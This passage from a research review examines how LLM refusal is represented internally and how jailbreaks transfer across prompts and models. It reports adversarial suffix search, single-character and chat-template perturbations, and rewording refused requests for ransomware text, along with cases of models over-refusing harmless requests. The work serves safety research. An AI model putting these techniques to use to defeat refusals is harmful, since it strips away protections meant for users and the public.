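A simple model accounts for both the angles and the table. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared core c and a separate part uᵢ, and that the core and the separate parts are all equally long and at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5. Removing one direction leaves half of the core, which may be enough for refusal. Averaging 11 directions mostly cancels the separate parts, so removing the average leaves only a twelfth of the core.

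Joad and colleagues found a similar shared core using *sparse autoencoders*, which break an activation into a small number of more interpretable features. A few features recurred across the categories, and many others were specific to particular topics or styles. They do not claim that their interventions prove the model normally refuses this way. They also report that removing the safety direction made refusals collapse in the safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma's 1.8% in the table.

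### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Steering shows what can force a refusal, but mapping failures depends more on whether activations predict which prompts will fail. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this with *probes*, small classifiers that predict an outcome from activations. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They then trained probes on five open models to tell successful attempts from failed ones, using only the activation at the last token of the prompt.

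On attack methods included in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time because the data was balanced.

The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model, which they describe as not safety-tuned, gave consistently better results. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

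The probes could have scored well partly by recognising the attack method and learning how often it works, without measuring any distance from refusal. Success rates differed greatly between methods. On Mistral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best over 90%. A probe that relied on recognising the method would fail on a new one, as these did. Either way, the probes didn't find a margin that holds for all attacks.

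Kirch and colleagues also compared linear probes, whose borders are flat, with non-linear ones. Simple neural-network probes carried over slightly better from one layer to another, raising average accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points. Changing the model's activations gave clearer evidence of curvature. Changes guided by non-linear probes shifted the model's behaviour more, and more reliably, than those guided by linear ones. The most effective non-linear intervention nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers.

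### Why the difference of averages can mislead

Kwon's prefill study includes a closer test of a single direction. With a weakened prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. All 70 had the same opening, so the two groups differed mainly in the outcome.

Kwon scored predictors of refusal by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best difference-of-averages direction across 29 layers and four token positions reached 0.727, a figure inflated by picking the best of so many candidates. Three principal components (the axes along which the activations vary most) gave 0.74, about 30 gave 0.84, and a probe on the full activation gave 0.85.

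Kwon infers that the decision is spread over many directions. However, the full probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is a projection onto one vector and its border is flat. The experiment therefore suggests that a single direction predicts refusal fairly well, but that subtracting averages is a poor way to find it.

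Standard statistics explains how this can happen. If both groups are bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary within a group, the best direction for telling them apart is proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the group averages. This matches the plain difference only when the clouds are round. Take activations with just two coordinates, let the averages differ by 1 in each, and let the variances be 9 and 1. The best direction then lies 39 degrees from the difference of averages, and its AUC is 0.77 compared with 0.67. The border is flat throughout.

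In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that the direction from a trained probe and the difference of averages were 63 degrees apart in Qwen3-1.7B. The model's refusals were due to lack of knowledge, not safety. The cloud of wrong answers was stretched at an angle to the boundary.

Kwon's figures are rough because they come from only 70 requests. The 95% interval for the full probe's advantage runs from 0.05 to 0.33, and small samples make predictors with many components look better than they are. The full probe again did better on Qwen2.5-7B (0.94 against 0.85), but on SmolLM2, a model from another developer, it did slightly worse than the single direction (0.81 against 0.83).

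The decision was also harder to control than to predict. Steering along the difference between refused and answered requests, at either of two layers, restored refusal in at most 7% of full-strength attacks.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate features

The original contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is ambiguous. Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the difference may reflect a judgement of harm, a decision to refuse, or both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused prompts with non-refused ones instead, but harmfulness and refusal still mostly occur together. Separating them requires harmful prompts that models answer or harmless prompts that they refuse.

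In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal representations of accepted harmful requests tended to lie near those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that follow the instruction, they lay nearer to those of other accepted requests. The model seems to encode whether a request is harmful at the first position and whether to refuse it a few tokens later.

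To test for cause and effect, the team appended a question asking whether the request could do harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". When they steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the team's forum post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The team agreed that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by bringing out words typical of refusals.

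A later attempt to repeat the test had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered models along a harmfulness direction, which reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But in a stricter run on Llama, with steering vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers. The study's causal evidence therefore comes from Qwen.

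Geometric evidence also supports a separation between harmfulness and refusal. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in activation that accompanies refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness axis at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. *HARC* (2026), however, reports that the two directions are nearly perpendicular at some layers but share a single axis at others.

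Such angles can be misleading. In an early version of the prefill study, Kwon took a low cosine as proof of separate features, but withdrew the claim after a better-controlled test. The refusal direction had partly captured alarming words in harmless prompts, and the model had refused 59% of those prompts.

If harmfulness and refusal are separate features, a jailbreak can work by lowering either signal or both. *HARC* compared three well-known attacks. One lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, another made the request look harmless while the refusal signal stayed active, and the third lowered both. A prompt can therefore have a large margin on one feature and a small one on the other, and a tester who measures only one feature will call some fragile prompts safe.

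### Do several directions act through one channel?

Most of these findings are compatible with the single-direction view. A model may represent many grounds for refusal and still combine them into one quantity that determines whether it refuses. The 11 directions of Joad and colleagues fit this account, because they differ in angle and in the style of refusal they produce but have much the same effect on how often the model refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) supports the account more directly. Removing the average direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 41.5%, whereas steering along other components of the same subspace garbled the output without controlling refusal.

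The channel might just be the opening words of the answer. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B along three directions that were 50 to 81 degrees apart, and each made most wrong answers open like a refusal, but only about a third became complete refusals. Writing the same opening into the answer, without changing any activations, gave the same proportion. Every refusal has to start with some opening words, so such a channel would exist no matter how many separate mechanisms produced refusals.

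The angles between directions help less than one might expect. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions the activations really use at the last template token, where the model is about to answer, with the participation ratio

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The result was between 8 and 15 for four models, even though the activations contain thousands of numbers. In so narrow a space, unrelated directions often look related. Depending on the model, 5% of chance pairs had a cosine above a level between 0.41 and 0.51. The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 in Joad and colleagues' study came from a different model but from a similar position, so they may be only slightly higher than chance would produce. The case for a shared core therefore depends on the interventions.

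Some interventions are evidence against a single direction. Kwon tried to reverse the prefill attack by adding back the whole difference between the activations of a refusing and a complying run. This restored refusal in 74% of new requests, while a random vector of equal length restored none. Adding the harmfulness direction alone restored refusal in 42%, compared with 13% for its random control. That direction therefore accounted for only part of the effect, and the rest came from other components of the activation difference.

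Reblitz-Richardson also found that at the sixteenth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, patching in activations from a more harmful version of a request raised the refusal signal, but patching in activations from a less harmful version did not measurably lower it. A linear score should respond equally in both directions. Removing harmful content did have a consistent effect below the fifteenth layer, so the decision to refuse or comply appears to be made by the sixteenth, and a margin measured that late would reflect its outcome.

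Even if prompts share one refusal direction, a prompt's projection on it may not show how large a push would change the model's response. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied steering for 100 concepts and offers an explanation of why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. It splits a steering vector into a part along the ideal path for a given prompt and a part perpendicular to that path. The perpendicular part can help or hinder steering, depending on which other concepts are active. Its effect is unpredictable within the paper's theory, even though its size can be estimated in advance. Two prompts with the same projection on the refusal direction could therefore need quite different pushes to switch the model between refusal and compliance.

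The one-channel account is therefore strongest for pushes towards refusal, in open models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Red-teamers would also need a prompt's projection to predict its failure probability under attacks nobody has tried yet. Kirch and colleagues came closest to testing this with held-out attacks, but neither linear nor non-linear probes reliably predicted whether those attacks would succeed.

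## Does an attack that works on one prompt work on similar prompts?

Researchers can test whether similar prompts are vulnerable to the same attack by taking an attack that works on one request and trying it on others. An attack *transfers* if it succeeds on a prompt or model it was not made for.

If failure probability varies gradually, transfer should depend on how close two requests are. Write x + a for request x with the adversarial suffix a appended. The definition of the Lipschitz constant L gives

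p(x′ + a) ≥ p(x + a) − L · d(x + a, x′ + a).

The guarantee for x′ weakens steadily as x′ gets farther from x. If failures were scattered, an attack's success on x would be a poor predictor of its success on even the most similar prompts.

Transfer between prompts is evidence of smoothness if it falls as the requests become less alike. A high transfer rate alone is not enough, because a suffix that works on every request transfers equally well to similar and dissimilar requests.

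### Suffixes that work on many requests

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the automated search behind most of this research. It swaps tokens in a suffix, one at a time, to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. They fitted a single suffix to 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. On Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, it worked on all 25 original requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama 2 7B, the figures were 88% and 84%. Such suffixes are called universal because they work almost as well on new requests as on the ones they were fitted to.

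Fitting a suffix to 25 requests at once favours suffixes that generalise. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) instead fits each of 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B to a single request, then tests them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Some suffixes therefore generalise fairly well without being fitted to several requests, but most remain narrow. Neither experiment tests whether suffixes transfer better to similar requests than to dissimilar ones.

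### Does transfer follow similarity of meaning?

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether suffixes made for one prompt work on others, using four open models. For each model, they took 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and ran the suffix search 100 times on each request from different random starting points, producing 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the 99 other requests, giving 990,000 combinations of source request, suffix and target request per model. A model labeled the answers, and a human who checked 2,000 of them agreed with the labels on 98.65%.

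When the successes were plotted on a grid of requests and suffixes, they formed bands: many suffixes worked on some requests, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Other suffixes worked on some requests but failed on the one the search had made them for. This is hard to explain if a suffix's success depends on how close a request is to the original, since the original is the closest request possible.

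To measure the effect of similarity, Ball and colleagues represented each request as a vector E(x) and took the cosine between two such vectors:

sim(x, x′) = E(x) · E(x′) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x′)‖).

They did this once with a separate sentence-embedding model and once with the attacked model's own activations. They then fitted

log(q / (1 − q)) = β₀ + β · sim(x, x′) + u(x′) + v(x) + w(a),

where q is the chance that suffix a, made for x, jailbreaks x′. The terms u, v and w are adjustments for the target request, the source request and the individual suffix. They let the model allow for the fact that some requests are easy and some suffixes strong.

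Two statistics summarise the fit. The *marginal R²* is the share of variance that similarity explains by itself, and the *conditional R²* is the share that similarity and the adjustments explain together. With V for variance, the usual formulas are

marginal R² = V_sim / (V_sim + V_adj + π²/3),
conditional R² = (V_sim + V_adj) / (V_sim + V_adj + π²/3),

where π²/3 is the variance that a logistic model leaves to chance. For Qwen 2.5 3B, similarity in the model's own activations has a variance of 0.42 on this scale, and the published figures imply about 5.1 for the adjustments. The marginal R² is then 0.42/8.8, or 4.8%, and the conditional R² is 63%.

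Across the four models and both kinds of vector, similarity alone explained between 0.0% and 4.8% of the variance (the marginal R²), with the highest value for Qwen. The conditional R², which also includes the effects of the particular request and suffix, ranged from about 61% to 79%. Knowing which request and suffix are involved is therefore far more useful than knowing how alike the two requests are.

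Similarity can explain a small share of the variance and still have a sizeable effect. In Qwen, each standard deviation of similarity multiplied the odds of success by 1.9, so a pair of requests two standard deviations more similar than average had about 13 times the odds of a pair two standard deviations less similar. The multiplier was also 1.9 for Llama 2 7B, but only 1.3 for Llama 3.2 1B and 1.06 for Vicuna 13B. In every model it was smaller when the vectors came from the separate embedding model, so similarity computed from the attacked model's own vectors predicts transfer better.

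### Push, shift and the strength of refusal

Ball and colleagues got much better predictions from what a suffix does to the activations. They used three quantities based on the refusal direction r and the activation h at the end of the instruction:

refusal connectivity = r · h(x),
suffix push = r · h(x) − r · h(x + a),
orthogonal shift = the length of h(x + a) − h(x) once its part along r is removed.

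Connectivity measures how strongly the request alone activates refusal. Push is how much the suffix lowers that signal, and the orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

Connectivity minus push is the projection on r that remains after the attack. If the border between refusal and compliance were flat and at right angles to r, the hidden score from the previous section would be

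s = b − connectivity + push,

so success should become likelier as push grows and less likely as connectivity grows. The signs came out that way in all four models when the three quantities went into one regression, although the effect of connectivity in Llama 3.2 was too weak to distinguish from zero. The orthogonal shift helped the attack in Qwen and Llama 3.2 and slightly hindered it in Vicuna and Llama 2.

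| Model | Similarity alone | Similarity with request and suffix identity | Push, shift and connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.8% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.5% | 70.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8% | 64.3% | 19.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.0% | 78.5% | 49.5% |

The table shows shares of variance explained, with similarity measured from the model's own activations. For three of the four models, the last column supports the idea that one internal score, push, largely determines whether this kind of attack works. But measuring push requires running the model on the attacked prompt, so it can't be used to predict the result from similar prompts.

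Adding similarity to this regression raised the explained share by at most 1.6 percentage points. This figure can understate the role of similarity. If a suffix pushes similar requests by similar amounts, the push term already captures that effect, so adding similarity explains little more.

To test whether these relationships are causal, Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to the suffix search on Llama 3.2. At the best of six reward strengths, the success rate across 40,000 request-suffix pairs rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but at the two highest strengths it fell below its starting level. In a second intervention, rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 of 2,000 pairs, also at the best of six strengths. Push and shift both seem to contribute to success, but increasing either one does not always help.

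In the other, the researchers used Vicuna to write ten rephrasings of every request, then compared the change in connectivity with the change in attack success. The correlation was negative, as expected, but only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, so connectivity explained 0.6% and 3% of the variance. Most of rewording's effect on attack success must come from something else.

### How a suffix makes the request matter less

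The work by Ben-Tov and colleagues suggests why similarity between requests counts for so little. At the last template token, the output y of attention at each layer is a sum that can be split into a part from the suffix, a part from the request and a remainder. Ben-Tov and colleagues define the dominance of the suffix as

D = (y_suffix · y) / ‖y‖².

The dominance of all the parts adds up to 1. Suffixes from the automated search had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers their dominance was close to 1, and the request's was close to 0. Blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly all of 1,000 successful attacks fail. Across 350 suffixes, dominance at the twentieth layer had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which the suffix worked.

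When two unrelated requests carry the same dominant suffix, their attention sums differ mainly in the request's part. If that part is close to zero, the model reaches nearly the same internal state for both, so the prompts would have similar activations despite their different meanings. Failures that are spread over every topic on a map of sentence embeddings could therefore form one tight cluster on a map of activations at that position. The model can still give a relevant answer, because each token of the answer can draw on the request directly.

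A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the detailed analysis covers one small model. The average generality of single-request suffixes ranged from 2% on Llama 3.1 8B to 35% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

### How many of the requests were close neighbours?

Ball and colleagues' data cannot rule out that an attack is more likely to work on a similar prompt than on a distant one. Their benchmark was not built to contain paraphrases. Its 100 requests cover ten categories of harm, so most pairs concern unrelated subjects, and even two requests about fraud usually ask for different things. The small marginal R² is therefore evidence about prompts that are far apart in meaning. Vulnerability could still vary smoothly across rewordings of a single request, and this R² would not reveal it.

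Share of variance is also a poor measure of how much a rare factor matters. If 1% of pairs are paraphrases, and a suffix works on 60% of paraphrases but 10% of other requests, then being a paraphrase makes success six times as likely. But it accounts for only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5² = 0.0025 of a total variance of 0.094, so R² on the ordinary scale is below 3%.

The rephrasing experiment used similar prompts, but its published result is the correlation with connectivity. To answer the question directly, we would need to know how often a suffix that works on one wording of a prompt also works on another.

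When their suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues gave one team member 30 seconds per request to reword the readable part of the prompt. Simple changes made nearly all of the failed attacks succeed, so successful prompts lay close to unsuccessful ones. But the team member was looking for wordings that worked, so the result doesn't show how a typical rewording behaves.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests a defence that compares incoming prompts with a store of known jailbreaks. In the test, a model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms until the prompts no longer matched the store. Only 20 of the altered prompts (1.4%) jailbroke the target, compared with 4.9% of the originals. Much of that gap could come from the filters, but there was also a gap among prompts that got past the defence's input check, where 20 of 48 altered prompts (42%) succeeded, compared with roughly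 71% of the originals. This suggests that a jailbreak weakens as its wording moves away from the version that worked, although 48 prompts that passed two filters are a small and unusual sample.

### Where similarity does matter

Many jailbreaks are templates, such as a role-play scenario, into which an attacker can insert any request. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) applied 24 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 13B and found that the model's activations at the two layers examined clustered by type of jailbreak. In those activations, then, two different requests in the same template are closer together than the same request in two templates.

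That finding changes what "similar prompt" should mean. Ball and colleagues measured similarity between the bare requests, before adding the suffix. If a prompt's position in activation space depends more on the attack's wording than on the request, the relevant neighbours of a jailbreak are other prompts built in the same way. But some clustering is expected, because prompts of one type share most of their words. A cluster is a failure region only if, when one of its prompts jailbreaks the model, the others tend to as well.

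The same study computed a vector for each type of jailbreak and found cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Steering with one type's vector also reduced the success of other types, in many cases to zero, which suggests that the types share a component. However, Kirch and colleagues found that their probes often did worse than guessing on attack methods absent from the training data. These results can both be true if the shared component is strong enough for steering to control the outcome, but too weak, relative to features specific to each type, for a probe to find.

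The clearest evidence that a model's behaviour fades as prompts become less similar comes from the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse a set of harmful requests. They also had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from those requests while keeping the rest, and they called each harmless remainder a refusal trigger. For example, a request for help with stealing documents from a locked cabinet became one about retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels, from a light paraphrase (level 1) to a vague summary that dropped several details (level 3).

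| Model and training | Trigger | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3, after | 71.4% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Llama 2, before | 22.2% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, after | 94.7% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 61.9% |

The percentages are refusal rates. The Llama 3 model was a version without safety training that was fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The Llama 2 model was the ordinary chat version, fine-tuned only on harmful requests, with a short agreeing phrase placed before each refusal.

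A light paraphrase barely changed the refusal rate and a loose one lowered it substantially, as it would if refusal varied smoothly with meaning. Part of the decline came from Llama 2 itself, which already refused fewer of the vaguer requests before fine-tuning. Subtracting the refusal rates from before fine-tuning leaves a training effect of 73, 78, 77 and 59 percentage points across the four levels, which is roughly flat until level 3. The same subtraction for Llama 3 gives 68, 67, 61 and 43 points.

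Xue and colleagues also found that the harmless questions refused by the fine-tuned Llama 2 lay closer to the triggers in activation space than the questions it answered. But refusal could spread much further, depending heavily on which harmless examples the model learned to answer. The Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when the fine-tuning used general harmless examples, but only 1% when it used harmless examples matched to the triggers.

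These are average rates over many prompts, measured by searching answers for stock refusal phrases. An average can decline gradually while individual prompts flip between refusal and compliance. The paraphrases also weren't chosen to break the pattern, so refusal can be smooth for typical rewordings and still have exceptions that an attacker searching for them will find.

### Transfer from one model to another

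Attacks also transfer between models, but unevenly. Zou and colleagues fitted suffixes to small open models, then tried several of them on 388 requests to commercial models. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% of those to GPT-4 and 2.1% of those to Claude 2. They suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because the suffixes were built on Vicuna, which had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

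Success rates for more recent attacks vary less, but still widely. The attacks *JailBound* (2026) developed on Qwen 2.5 14B succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.9% on a small Gemma 3 model. In *SoK* (2026), which compares many jailbreak methods, the method that transferred best averaged about 43%.

Transfer between models is often asymmetric. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for prompt injection. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

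When every model faces the same attacks, some asymmetry in transfer arises simply because fewer attacks break the stronger models. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, 100 break a strong model, 400 break a weak one and 80 break both. Transfer is then 80% from strong to weak and 20% from weak to strong. If the two models failed independently, about 40 attacks would break both, and the rates would be 40% and 10%, which is the same four-to-one ratio. The evidence for a shared weakness is that 80 attacks break both models instead of 40. *TRAP* describes the attacks that break the strongest model as roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones. We would expect this if attacks differed mainly in strength and models mainly in how strong an attack they can withstand.

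Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer a more specific explanation, which is that attacks transfer between models that represent prompts alike. They put 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models, with ten answers to each prompt. To compare two models, they listed each model's 100 nearest neighbours for every one of 10,000 harmless prompts, using activations from late in the network. The similarity of the models is then

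m = (neighbour pairs that both models list) / (neighbour pairs that at least one model lists).

If the two lists for every prompt had half their entries in common, m would be 50/150, or 0.33.

Transfer between two models is strong when a prompt's strength on one predicts its success on the other. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, no highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, perhaps because certain jailbreak templates work on almost every model. To test whether similarity increases transfer, the researchers trained one model on another's answers to harmless instructions, in three pairings. This increased both the models' similarity, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and the success of transferred jailbreaks, even though the trained model had seen none of the other model's answers to harmful requests.

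This is also indirect evidence about prompts. The measure m depends only on which prompts a model places near each other. If failures were scattered without regard to those neighbourhoods, there would be no particular reason to expect two models with similar neighbourhoods to fail on the same prompts. However, training a model on another model's answers changes more than the trained model's neighbourhoods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the neighbourhoods as the cause.

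In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) map models rather than prompts. They asked 82 models from 24 providers the same questions, turned the answers into sentence embeddings and placed models with similar answers close together. Attack success rates varied fairly smoothly across the map. A method that combines the map with attack results from 50 test prompts, instead of 2,622, identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. However, with 50 prompts the method gives 84% of the weight to the results from those prompts, and the map alone scored 0.87. The map helps most with five prompts or fewer.

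Such a map is smooth partly because refusals resemble one another, so models that refuse equally often tend to land close together. But a model's position also tracked its vulnerability on maps made only from answers to harmless questions, where similar refusals are a less likely explanation.

Helm and colleagues repeated the exercise with one model, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 system prompts. Its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% and again varied smoothly with the model's answers. A system prompt is part of the input, so this is closer to a map of prompts, but the distances are between the model's answers, not between the wordings of the system prompts. Each point on either map is also an average over thousands of attacks, so two neighbouring points could have the same rate even if entirely different attack prompts succeeded at each.

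## How often does a small edit turn a refusal into compliance?

The gradual decline in refusals that Xue and colleagues measured was an average over many prompts. To find individual flips from refusal to compliance, researchers slightly change one refused prompt at a time and check whether the model complies. They alter characters or spaces, change the formatting or template around the request, or reword the request while keeping its meaning.

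Changing one character is the smallest possible edit to a text, but it can change the model's input considerably. A common word is usually a single token. The tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) often splits a misspelling of that word into several, so one typo can replace one token with three and shift the position of every later token. If a one-character edit turns a refusal into compliance, the change is abrupt when measured by edit distance, but the two prompts may be far apart in token embeddings.

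### Characters and spaces

Through an error in another experiment, Lin, Brown and colleagues discovered that adding a single space could stop a model from refusing (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024). They then tested eight families of open models on 100 harmful requests. They put the space at the end of the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, so it came just before the model's answer.

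| Model | Harmful answers without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

These figures count every answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase. In a manual check of 80 answers, that rule was right for 74.

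Lin and colleagues trace the effect to how tokenizers split training text. A tokenizer normally merges a space with the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token, and the token that most often follows it is a number. With the space added, many models began their answers with a number, as if starting a list, which none of them did without it. Llama 2 normally begins its answers with a space anyway, which may be why the extra one did no harm. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, adding a space token to the examples for only one copy. The attack then succeeded 23% of the time on the copy trained with the added space and 99% on the other.

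On Vicuna, the same edit therefore flipped nearly every prompt in the same direction, so the failures were easy to predict even though they were erratic when measured by edit distance.

The effect was already nearly absent in Llama 3, and Lin and colleagues could not test closed models, whose templates users cannot edit. Users can still change characters in their own requests. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made 25 random variants of each of 450 harmful prompts, typically altering 5% of the characters. The largest increases in success rate on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 ranged from 11 to 21 percentage points. Changes scattered through the prompt tended to work better than a block of random characters inserted in one place. In one case, changing a single character made Llama 3.1 8B comply.

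The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these flips, though some may reflect only a tiny change in the hidden score. The altered prompts had 25 chances to succeed and the original had only one. The results therefore show that many refused prompts have a close variant that gets a harmful response, but they don't show that a typical typo would produce one.

### Templates and formatting

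*ChatBug* (2024) attributes another weakness to the chat template. Developers train chat models on conversations in one rigid format, but users don't have to follow it. Models refused less often when an attacker changed the format or put a few tokens in the part reserved for the model's answer.

Indirect evidence also suggests that refusal is tied to format. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions, presented either in the chat template or as plain text, and then tested every model in the chat template. A small Gemma 2 model complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before this training, 19.2% after the plain-text version and 51.4% after the chat version. Both versions used the same instructions, so the format made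 the difference. However, the large jump occurred only when both the small model and the larger one used the chat template during training. When only the small model did, the rate was 18.3%.

Formatting can also cause false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models to classify texts while adopting various personas, using nine versions of the instructions. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the prompts that left the answer format open, but only 13.2% of prompts across all three answer formats. Because the formats were about equally common, nearly all of its refusals must have come from the open-ended prompts. Telling the model to reply only with a label almost eliminated refusals.

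Yet in the study's overall analysis, prompt wording is the least important of four factors, behind the model, the task and the persona. Several of the 16 models almost never refused under any wording, while others refused often, so differences between models dominate the analysis. Wording can still have a large effect on a particular model.

### Rewording prompts that a model has refused

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested rewordings of 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, all of which asked for malicious material such as ransomware notes. Each prompt had 25 rewordings of five kinds, such as giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the rewordings and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. However, 31.8% of GPT-4.1's prompts and 27.7% of GPT-4o's had at least one *escape*, a rewording that led to full or partial compliance.

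The escapes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. All 87 of GPT-4.1's escapes came from 21 of the 66 prompts (32%), an average of about four each. If every rewording had the same independent 5.3% chance of escaping, about 74% of the prompts would have had at least one escape, since 1 − 0.947^25 is 0.74. For GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts at least one escape in 67% of prompts, more than twice the actual share.

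Heverin also measured the mixture of outcomes around each prompt with *boundary entropy*:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where the pⱼ are the shares of refusals, partial compliance and full compliance among the 25 answers. H is zero if all the answers are of one type and 1.58 if the three types are equally common. A prompt with 21 refusals and four cases of full compliance has an entropy of 0.63. The median was zero for both models, which follows directly from the counts, because more than two-thirds of the prompts had no escapes at all. Heverin's pooled figures, 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for GPT-4o, cannot reveal concentration either. They depend only on the overall mix of outcomes, and would be the same if the escapes were spread evenly over the prompts.

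The kind of material requested made a large difference. On GPT-4.1, 24.0% of the rewordings got past the model's refusal when the request was for ransomware text, 9.3% when it was for keylogger code and none when it was for malware code. On GPT-4o, the figures were 16.0%, 6.7% and none. Which of the five kinds of rewording was used mattered much less, with an effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) below 0.09 on both models.

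Heverin concludes that the content of a request matters more than its phrasing. But even among the prompts with escapes, only about one rewording in six succeeded. Content may determine whether a prompt is near the border between refusal and compliance, and wording or chance may then determine whether the model complies with a particular version.

This was an exploratory study by one author, with answers coded by hand. It collected only one answer per rewording, so it cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation in sampling. Some rewordings also asked for less detail or a purely conceptual description, so a model that complied with one may have been responding to a milder request.

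In other settings, phrasing can greatly affect refusals. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) examined harmless requests for recommendations. Requests for a list were never refused, but two wordings that asked about advice or trust were refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. No wording led to a refusal for restaurants, so content mattered too.

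### How the same data can look smooth or erratic

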